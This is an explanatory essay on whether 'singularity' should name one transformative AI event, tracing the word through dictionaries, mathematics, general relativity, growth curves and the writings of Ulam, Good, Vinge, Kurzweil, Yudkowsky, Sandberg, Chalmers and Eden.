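# Should "singularity" stay the name of one transformative event or become a common word?

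## What does "singularity" mean in mathematics, physics and ordinary speech?

"Singularity" was an English noun before mathematicians and physicists adopted it as a technical term. Since the 1980s it has also meant a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence, changes human affairs beyond prediction or control. People disagree about whether the word should keep this last meaning. The disagreement grew in July 2026, when Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X and Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast three days later. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* called Altman's remark a claim about a word, not a new capability. Critics of the remark also disagreed about whether the word has one precise meaning. A commentary in DT Next's *AI hype* said the term "has a precise meaning", while Live Science's *Elon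 Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* acknowledged that definitions vary.

Speakers have four options. They can reserve the word for one event, under a fixed definition, and treat other uses as mistakes. The writer Michael Anissimov did this in a passage reprinted in Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012). For him, the word refers to greater-than-human intelligence speeding up progress, not to life extension, nanotechnology or flying cars. Speakers can also qualify the word with an adjective, normally "technological", to distinguish the event from the singularities of mathematics and physics. They can replace it with narrower names, such as "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good coined in 1965 for machines that design better machines in a self-reinforcing loop, or "superintelligence", an intellect that greatly exceeds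 the best humans in nearly all fields. Or they can release it, letting it become an ordinary term for fast change, and stop correcting people.

Someone could combine these, for example by replacing the word in technical papers while letting it become a common word in conversation. But anyone who talks of "confusion", "dilution" or "precise meaning" assumes something about what the word already meant.

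### Ordinary speech

In ordinary speech, "singularity" means the quality of being odd, remarkable or one of a kind. Merriam-Webster's *singularity* entry dates the word to the 14th century, and Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *singularity* entry traces it through French to the Latin *singularis*, "alone (of its kind)". The word can also mean a curious object. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Singularity* (1913) illustrates this sense with a line from Shakespeare in which a visitor passes through a gallery and takes pleasure in its "many singularities".

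In this sense, the word names a property, usually one that comes in degrees, so one sculptor's work can have more singularity than another's. The property has no date, and nobody can be "in" it. People still use the word this way, though it sounds a bit formal. Merriam-Webster's recent examples, as of May 2026, included a film journalist crediting *Thelma & Louise* with "long-lasting singularity". A few lines away, a science writer described runaway AI self-improvement, "sometimes called the singularity". The dictionary's numbered definitions did not include the AI use at that point.

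The public has used the word "singularity" for some six hundred years, so making it a common word for fast change would add a meaning that the old sense doesn't contain. The old sense does contain uniqueness, but that is at most a weak argument for reserving the word for a single event, since words drift from their Latin roots all the time and nobody minds.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving well. The standard example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero has no answer. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value of x, whose graph is a V, equals 0 at x = 0, but the graph has a corner there and therefore no slope, so mathematicians count that point as a singularity too. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries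 defines the technical sense by an infinite value, while Merriam-Webster defines it by a missing derivative (the slope, or rate of change).

Complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, classifies isolated singularities by how the function behaves near them. The function sin(z)/z has no value at 0, where the formula gives 0/0, but its values approach 1 as z approaches 0 from any direction. Mathematicians call this a removable singularity because defining the function's value at 0 as 1 removes it. At a pole, such as 0 in 1/z, the size of the function grows without limit as z approaches from any direction.

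An essential singularity is an isolated singularity that is neither removable nor a pole. Take e^(1/z), again at 0. Come in along the positive numbers and the function is already about 22,000 at z = 0.1. Come in along the negative numbers and it is about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1 while its value runs round a circle faster and faster. The function is not heading for any number, nor for infinity. In every disc around 0, however small, its values come as close as one likes to every complex number there is. (The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity" in 1958, when he reported a conversation with John von Neumann about the pace of technology. Danaylov quotes the passage.)

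### Exponential growth and finite-time singularities

Singularities come up in discussions of progress mostly through growth curves. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 at time t = 0 and grows at rate x'. If the rate is proportional to x, say x' = 0.1x, then x = e^(0.1t), which is exponential growth. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of x, say x' = 0.1x², then x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is hyperbolic growth.

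| Time t | x under x' = 0.1x | x under x' = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

The gap in the last row is easiest to explain using 1/x. Under the square rule, 1/x starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per unit of time, so it would reach 0 at t = 10, but there is no number x for which 1/x is 0. Doubling times also explain the gap. Under the proportional rule x always takes about 6.9 units of time to double, whereas under the square rule it doubles after 5 units, again after 2.5 more, and again after 1.25 more. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before t = 10.

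A quantity in a mathematical model has a finite-time singularity if it becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth never produces one, however fast it is, because its value is finite at every date. The curve e^(t/10), for example, reaches roughly 27 followed by 42 zeros at t = 1,000, which is still finite. In everyday speech "exponential" often just means very fast, so people may wrongly suppose that a steep enough exponential curve must end in a singularity.

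The example shows two difficulties in finding such a date in real data. First, the date depends heavily on the exponent. Replacing x² with x to the power 1.1 moves the singularity from t = 10 to t = 100, and a power of exactly 1 removes it. Second, early data barely distinguish the rules. In the row for t = 1, the values are 1.105 and 1.111, a difference of about half a percent, which is too small for most real measurements of an economy or a technology to detect. A forecaster who has only the early part of the curve must therefore largely assume the exponent.

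### Physics

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, a gravitational singularity is loosely a place where the theory's description of spacetime breaks down, as inside a black hole. The word "place" is imprecise because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains, a location needs a well-behaved geometry, and the geometry is what fails. The most widely accepted solution is to describe singularities in terms of paths through spacetime. An astronaut who falls into a black hole has, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "run out of world" when her path stops after a finite time on her own watch, with no possible continuation.

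The event horizon is distinct from the singularity. It is the boundary around a black hole from beyond which no signal returns. For a non-rotating black hole with the Sun's mass, the horizon would have a radius of about three kilometres, and for one with the Earth's mass, a little under a centimetre. An astronaut falling through the horizon sees her watch tick normally and cannot detect the crossing by any measurement confined to her surroundings. To someone watching from far away, her watch seems to slow without limit and she never quite reaches the horizon.

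A horizon does not require extreme density. A couple of hundred million solar masses of water at ordinary density would lie inside its own horizon. One common set of coordinates misleadingly gives an infinite value at the horizon, but a better set removes it, whereas no change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre. General relativity also allows singularities without a black hole around them. On the standard models, any path in our universe traced back far enough ends at the Big Bang. Theorists also study "naked" singularities, which are not hidden by a horizon.

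Writers who use black holes as a metaphor don't always mean the same part. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge introduced the technological sense of "singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece that referred to the knotted spacetime at a black hole's centre, which is the singularity. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the present to gliding over an event horizon while everything seems the same as before, as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported. Bostrom's physics is right, but it describes the horizon rather than the breakdown at the centre, which is what "singularity" refers to. "Horizon" is the right word if the point of the metaphor is that outsiders cannot see what lies beyond, or that nobody feels the crossing.

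### Physicists have no complete definition either

Physics has no fixed meaning of "singularity" from which the technological use could have strayed. Everyone agrees that general relativity allows singularities, but there is widespread disagreement about what exactly they are.

The idea that "the path runs out" is hard to make exact. If every path with a finite length and no continuation counted, the flat, empty spacetime of special relativity would be singular, because a traveller whose acceleration grows without bound can run out of path even there. Physicists could count only the paths of freely falling bodies, but in 1968 Robert Geroch described a spacetime in which all of those paths go on forever, while an astronaut with a rocket and a finite tank of fuel still runs out of time. The definition with the most support, which the philosopher John Earman called "semiofficial", therefore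 uses a more technical measure of a path's length. It correctly classes flat spacetime as non-singular, but it also classes Geroch's spacetime as non-singular, without explaining why the astronaut's path shouldn't count.

Other approaches have worked less well. Some physicists think of a singularity as a set of missing points and have tried to add them back, but the added points tend to be arbitrarily close to every other point of spacetime, so the Big Bang would be next to everything happening now. Most popular accounts describe a singularity as a place where curvature grows without limit, but unlimited curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a path through spacetime to end.

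Specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Earman and the physicist Christopher Clarke want a single rigorous definition, so that questions about singularities can be stated precisely. About a decade before Clarke and Earman made that case, Geroch and his co-authors held in 1982 that general relativity works perfectly well without one. The philosopher Erik Curiel argues that no single definition is canonical and that none needs to be, since different definitions suit different investigations. Some physicists and philosophers have proposed replacing "singularities", which sounds like a kind of object, with "singular spacetimes".

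The lack of an agreed definition has not made the word useless in physics, so it is not by itself a reason to give up the word elsewhere. But physicists have an advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their rival definitions almost never conflict, and a physicist who proves a theorem about singularities has to state which condition the theorem uses. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking could prove in the 1960s that singularities must form under certain conditions because they used incomplete paths as their criterion, regardless of which criterion others preferred.

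### What a singularity says about the model

Scientists usually take a singularity in a model as a sign that they have applied the model beyond its limits. Newton's law gives an infinite gravitational potential at zero distance from a point mass, but physicists don't expect to find that infinity in nature. Geometrical optics gives infinitely bright light along certain curves, so physicists switch to a better theory of light. Many physicists view general relativity the same way and expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace its singularities with something better behaved. Pedroni starts from that expectation in *The singular case of spacetime singularities in quantum gravity*, but cautions that a spacetime singularity is better understood as a global property of spacetime than as a thing. The expectation is unproven, and work by the physicist Aron Wall in 2013 raised serious problems for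 it. Some physicists accept the singularities that general relativity predicts.

The case is less contested for growth curves. Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors showed that the human population had grown roughly hyperbolically over several millennia, and a hyperbola fitted to such a record reaches infinity at a definite date. The population cannot become infinite, so the growth rule must fail before that date, just as growth in proportion to the square of x must stop before t = 10.

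A major event can still happen near the date of a singularity. If we treat two asteroids as points falling toward each other under Newton's law, the equations give an infinite speed at a definite moment. Real asteroids have surfaces, so they collide slightly before that moment, at a finite speed.

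## How did the word come to name an event in technology?

The mathematicians' word entered discussion of technology through an obituary. After John von Neumann, whose work included set theory, quantum mechanics and computer design, died in 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for a memorial article. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled in a single sentence a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

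The phrase may be von Neumann's or Ulam's. Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before it, on the chance that people will lose interest in science, but not in the singularity sentence. He did not date the conversation. The wording existed by 30 December 1957, when Ulam sent a hasty first draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann had worked. The typescript, which survives with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), contains the sentence word for word. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change anything.

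Ulam liked to describe his friend in mathematical metaphors. A page later he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where its original formula works. The endless sum 1 + x + x² + x³ + … has a value only for x between −1 and 1, where it equals 1/(1 − x). But 1/(1 − x) also equals −1/2 at x = 3, so it extends the sum to points where the sum has no value. It cannot extend the sum to x = 1, where 1/(1 − x) has a singularity. A forecaster who extends the past this way would also be stuck at a singularity, though Ulam didn't connect the two metaphors himself.

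It is unclear how literally Ulam meant "essential". Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no value, not even infinity. Read strictly, his phrase therefore means that the trend can no longer be used to predict what follows, not that progress becomes infinite. He may not have intended anything so precise, since "some" sounds vague. The sentence gives no date and doesn't mention a machine more intelligent than a person, although von Neumann had been working on a theory of automata, which Ulam discusses elsewhere in the article. It doesn't mention black holes either, and physicists did not adopt that name until the 1960s.

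### Good's explosion

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a mechanism under a different name, "intelligence explosion." It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

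The argument starts from a machine that is already better than any human, so it needs a reason to expect one. Good addressed this by responding to an objection that B. V. Bowden made on British television in 1962. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that building a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would waste money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the doubling, and later writers still treat the step from human-level to superhuman machines more briefly than any other part of the argument.

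Good used the word "explosion", not "singularity", in the passage that made the paper famous. An explosion is a process with a cause and a speed, whereas a singularity is a point. Good also made little of unpredictability, though he came close to it in his introduction, where he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines and asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

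Later accounts have tied him to the word anyway. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him only with the concept "later known as" the technological singularity, but its heading could easily lead a reader to think he coined the term. The credit is fair if the concept is the runaway, but less fair if it is a limit on what anyone can foresee, the next writer's central idea.

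### Vinge's columns, stories and paper

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, said he first used the term "technological singularity" at a scientific panel in 1982. He realized there that once people made a machine with human-equivalent intelligence, things would soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative drive would no longer come from humans. He gave this account in a January 2001 interview in the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* under "Singularity".

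Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that human history would then have reached "a kind of singularity". He said this transition would be as impenetrable as the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole, and that the world would pass far beyond our understanding.

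He had a professional interest in the singularity, and in 1983 he used the word for a limit on storytelling as much as for an event in the world. In the same passage, he complained that it already haunted science-fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

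Vinge then wrote stories about it. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) describes three of them, written between 1984 and 1986, in which a few people sealed off from time in devices called "bobbles" come out to find that everybody else has vanished. As they reconstruct the last years before the disappearance, they find that innovations that once took years had begun to take months and then days, and then the record stops. The characters call the event the Singularity. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge told his readers to expect a real Singularity in their lifetimes.

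The full statement came at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Aware that enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years already, he pinned himself to dates and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways in which it might come about:

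- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the natural human intellect.

Only the first of Vinge's four causes is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. He thought people would probably reach superhuman intelligence more easily by amplifying human minds than by building artificial ones, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in us. One project he suggested was letting teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments. Using "singularity" to mean an AI takeover therefore leaves out three of his four causes, though he often reasoned as if the machine were the main case.

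All four involve greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge called "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. Much like Good, he reasoned that greater intelligence would speed up progress, and that this progress would include creating still greater intelligence in even less time.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge calls the event a singularity because it is a point where our models must be discarded. His best analogy is biological, and he does not mention black holes. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can test the results in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would put us in a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. Vinge also compares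 the event to the shock wave in a fast-moving gas, which moves closer as the speed passes a critical value, and he describes science-fiction writers as feeling "an opaque wall" across the future.

The comparisons changed over ten years, but the reason for the name did not. In a remark preserved by Elon University, Vinge explained that he called the event a singularity because things beyond it are "completely unknowable". He also described his vision there as "very narrow" compared with other apocalypses people were then describing: if we make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and that's it.

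He also allowed that the event might never happen. If the brain's computing power turned out to be far greater than most researchers supposed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress. So in 1993 he was using the word for a specific hypothesis that could prove false in a way he had described, and rapid technical progress alone would not have counted as a singularity.

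### Who used "technological singularity" first?

Sources give three dates for the coinage. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) included a scan of the January 1983 *Omni* column and presented it as the first use. The blog Afflictor credited the 1993 essay, and Vinge himself named the 1982 panel.

The 1993 date is wrong for the word, because Vinge had already used it in the same sense in his 1983 *Omni* column. Some of the confusion may come from simple slips, since History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates that column to January 1993. The 1983 date is right for the word in print but doubtful for the phrase "technological singularity", because Vinge writes "a kind of singularity" and then "this singularity" when he names the event.

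The only evidence for 1982 is Vinge's memory nineteen years later, but it is decent evidence. He had nothing obvious to gain by moving the date back a few months. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes the *Omni* column as his first "in-print" attempt at the subject, which fits an earlier spoken one. The dictionary's earliest quotation is the *Omni* column, and its editors are still looking for examples from before 1983.

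Vinge therefore probably said "technological singularity" in 1982, and he certainly used "singularity" for the event in print in January 1983. The full term was in print by 1993, in the title of his NASA paper, and an earlier use may well turn up in his fiction or its afterwords. Even in the NASA paper he mostly wrote "the Singularity" and used the full term only once in the running text.

Vinge was not the first person to apply "singularity" to human history, since Ulam's sentence is a quarter of a century older. Vinge had quoted that sentence by 1993. He correctly introduced it as a paraphrase of von Neumann, but a few lines later he wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which turned an uncertain attribution into a firm one. He also distinguished von Neumann's idea from his own. He thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress going so far that its results became unknowable,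 not the creation of minds greater than ours.

The *Locus* interview suggests that Vinge did not take the word from Ulam. He recalled looking for precursors when he wrote the NASA essay, and mentioned the obituary while discussing that search, so he had probably chosen the word long before he found the earlier use. If so, two circles of mathematicians borrowed the term separately, a generation apart, for related but different ideas. That complicates any appeal to the original meaning, since Ulam's use did not involve superhuman intelligence and Vinge first explained his with a comparison from physics.

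### The capital S and the Singularitarians

Vinge capitalised the word in his 1980s fiction, where the characters call the event the Singularity, and in the afterword to his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). In the 1993 paper he thought it "fair to call this event a singularity", and added in brackets that it would be "the Singularity" for the purposes of that paper. The label applied only within the document, as when a contract calls one particular house "the Property". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), his revision of the text for a magazine, dropped the "I think" before "fair" but kept the bracketed caveat.

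Other people used the capital without any caveat, some before 1993. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character asks "Have you ever heard of Singularity?", with no article, and explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms us. The character credits Vinge by name but doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. By 1999, according to Brand, many people had adopted the term as shorthand for the acceleration and merging of technologies. Nanotechnology enthusiasts expected the turning point to be a molecular-scale machine that could copy itself. Others expected computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to trigger advances in one another.

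So the capital letter in "Singularity" indicates that there is only one such event, but not which one. Listeners can't hear the capital, so in speech it doesn't convey even that.

In the NASA paper, Vinge predicted that the event would loom larger over human affairs until the notion became "a commonplace". He meant the idea rather than the word, and he did not consider its spread harmful. He listed the faster spread of radical ideas among the symptoms that the event was getting closer. He had noticed that his own ideas used to take decades to reach the wider culture and now took about eighteen months, though he granted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The paper's opening notice helped it spread by letting anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole text, and Vinge later noted reports of versions in Belorussian and Punjabi.

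The capitalized "Singularity" soon attracted both believers and people who mocked them. In 1994 a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* described it as an illness whose victims talk excitedly about how pointless it is to work in doomed industries such as microelectronics. Brand reported that some enthusiasts called the event the "techno-rapture" and had agreed on a date for it, 2035, give or take a few years.

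Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, is usually credited with coining "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, narrowed the term in his *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. Someone could meet Plus's definition and still dread the event. Vinge, who had called physical extinction one possibility and not necessarily the scariest, might have qualified.

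### Kurzweil's date

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He also adopted the term "Singularitarian" and loosened its meaning again, to someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

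Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period, where Vinge meant a point, and identifies it by the pace of change. Vinge's use of the word requires superhuman intelligence, which is only part of Kurzweil's account. Kurzweil also wrote at length about life after the Singularity, which is odd if the name means that nobody can see past it.

Kurzweil's dates show how his use of the word differs from Vinge's. He expected human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, forecasts he repeated in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. In Vinge's paper, the Singularity is the arrival of beings more intelligent than humans, "shortly" after human-equivalent ones. By that definition, Kurzweil's 2029 forecast would put the Singularity around 2030, near the end of the range Vinge had given and about fifteen years before Kurzweil's own date.

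Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045 rests on exponential growth in computing, and an exponential curve is finite at every date. He acknowledged that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture, but wrote that the change will look like a sudden break to people with our present limits. The look of the curve cannot supply a date, though, because where the break appears depends on how many years the graph covers. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year graph of it seems to lie flat and then shoot up near year ten, while a twenty-year graph seems to lie flat through year ten and shoot up near year twenty.

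Kurzweil therefore had to choose a threshold. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. A threshold of a million times would have put the date about ten doublings earlier. The year 2045 can still be meaningful as a forecast of computing power, but it depends on how much machine intelligence he decided was enough, and the word "singularity" doesn't specify an amount.

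Many readers now associated the word with Kurzweil. In April 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker*, discussing the computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, introduced "the Singularity" as Kurzweil's term and explained it as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger. But Kurzweil expects that moment in 2029, sixteen years before the Singularity.

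## Which different events has the word named?

*The New Yorker* gave its readers one meaning of the word in 2011, but several writers had already tried to sort out all of them. The usual starting point is Yudkowsky's (2007) short essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which splits the people who discussed the Singularity into three camps, each with a core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

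| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far, and technology will soon improve on them, which will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
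| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence before it hits physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The strong claim about an explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average. If the average is 0.9, one improvement sets off about nine others in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction.

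Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099, long after machines have become smarter than people. Nobody can make that prediction if the strong event-horizon claim is true. If the strong explosion claim is true, the prediction is far too low, because smarter designers working at the speed of transistors would have improved chips much faster than the old doubling rate. These two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out, because if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict a rapid climb to superintelligence.

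The objection applies directly to Kurzweil, whose curves extend sixteen years past human-level AI. But the strong event-horizon claim is also easy to doubt. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves only an equally good player could foresee. A weak player who can't foresee its moves can still safely predict that it will win.

Yudkowsky's schools use "singularity" to mean different things. Conflicting claims alone would not make the word ambiguous, since palaeontologists can disagree about what killed the dinosaurs and still mean the same event by "the extinction of the dinosaurs". Accelerating change is a trend that, as he describes it, has been going on for at least 5,000 years. The event horizon comes when a mind smarter than any human appears. Such minds might later cause an intelligence explosion, but it might never happen. So one of these could occur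 without the other two.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called Apocalyptism. It arises when someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, picks up none of the three theses, and concludes that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge event and have made a religion of it. Apocalyptism has no premises that anyone could check.

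Nine years later Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, made a similar complaint about films. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he wrote that *Terminator* and other popular films had tied the word to malevolent robots hunting people. Critics then attacked the films' plots, although nearly all the serious hypotheses rule out a robot uprising and describe a danger from machines that are indifferent to us.

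### From three meanings to nine

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found more meanings in the literature. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine. He agreed that the major groupings were accelerating change, a prediction horizon (his name for the event horizon) and an intelligence explosion, and he credited Bostrom with noticing them as early as 1998. The other six were:

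- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the development of still better ones;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a phase transition, where life or society shifts to a new form of organisation;
- a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability until there is a crisis;
- an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down;
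- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date.

Some of these events are close to opposites. People who expect accelerating change usually think the Singularity is when change becomes very fast, whereas an inflection point is when change begins to slow. David LePoire fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and found that their midpoint fell in 1925, so in the inflection sense physics had its singularity a century ago. Yudkowsky had already objected to the inflection meaning, which came from an old Extropian FAQ, arguing that a definition alone doesn't tell anyone why the moment matters.

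Phase transitions can happen more than once. The economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of exponential growth, which correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first mode, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. If each shift to a faster mode is a singularity, two have already happened, and Hanson proposed that another might follow this century. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when "the" Singularity will arrive.

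Superintelligence could even emerge without any acceleration. Suppose machine ability rises by one point a year from zero, while all human ability lies between 95 and 105. For the first 95 years, the machines are less able than every human. Over the next ten, they overtake everyone, though their rate of improvement never changes. Sandberg calls this a "linear singularity" and traces the idea to a sketch by Yudkowsky.

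Sandberg also thought that writers often merged several meanings of the word because the events it named would probably occur together. His example was Vinge's 1993 paper, which he lists under the prediction horizon but also reads as a restatement of Good's loop. There was also confusion over whether a singularity should be local or global, whether it should take hours or centuries, and whether the event, its uniqueness or the long trend behind it was what mattered.

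### Does anything have to become infinite?

Some critics assumed that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismissed it as physically impossible. Sandberg thought this unfortunate, since few people, if any, believe in infinite progress. The philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless worked out what infinite progress would require.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) begins with a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' working time, and that AI systems of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings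 happen before the end of the fourth year, just as infinitely many happen before a fixed date under the square rule for growth. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date.

Chalmers thinks this process "would truly deserve the name", but accepts that physics almost certainly rules it out, because even in a classical universe the supply of energy may be finite. He therefore separates three senses of the word. The very strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The loose sense covers ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, "perhaps the core sense", is an intelligence explosion through Good's loop, even if speed doesn't also explode and nothing becomes infinite. The community on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, also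 settled on this meaning.

Chalmers's moderate sense can be tested because he says how far the explosion must go. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He is less strict about time and would allow decades for the step from slightly superhuman machines to superintelligent ones, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he later gave a single definition for "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)", which makes the two terms synonyms.

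In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much intelligence is enough.

In his model, the two come about two years apart. The level of AI, A, starts at 1, and human engineers are at level 100. While humans do the engineering, A grows at a rate proportional to itself, and Kendiukhov assumes that it doubles every 18 months, as processor performance did. It reaches 100 after about ten years. From then on AI does the engineering, A grows at a rate proportional to its square, and it becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. The weak singularity is therefore in year 10 and the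 strong one in year 12. These dates are only illustrative, because processor speed is a crude measure of intelligence.

The strong definition has two problems. Kendiukhov concedes that the infinite value cannot be reached in practice, so his definition describes a point in a model, not a historical event. He also claims that if the strong singularity occurs, every other kind has already occurred. This holds for superintelligence but not for the inflection point, because a curve that climbs to infinity never slows down.

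What decides whether a curve becomes infinite can be even subtler than the choice between x and x². Hans Moravec, a roboticist, explored equations for the growth of knowledge X, two of which differ only in whether a logarithm is squared:

- X' = (1 + log X)·X, which gives X = exp(eᵗ − 1) and is finite at every date;
- X' = (1 + (log X)²)·X, which gives X = exp(tan t) and is infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

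Both curves start at 1. At t = 1 the first is at 5.6 and the second at 4.7, but by t = 1.5 the first is at about 33 and the second at about 1.3 million. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil defended growth like the first curve's and tentatively ruled out anything faster, because he found infinite information implausible.

### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

Eden thought the accounts had more in common than this variety suggests. He and his colleagues had collected essays by advocates and critics, each followed by a rebuttal, in the 2013 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. He concluded that all careful accounts of a technological singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three features.

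Superintelligence means artificial or posthuman minds so much more intelligent than ours that measures such as IQ stop being meaningful. Acceleration means a growing rate of change in some quantity, such as intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output or the density of energy flow. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history beyond which we cannot foresee events. Eden compares it to a black hole's event horizon and accepts that the turning point could take a few hours or decades. The 2013 volume's definition left out superintelligence because its editors thought it was implied.

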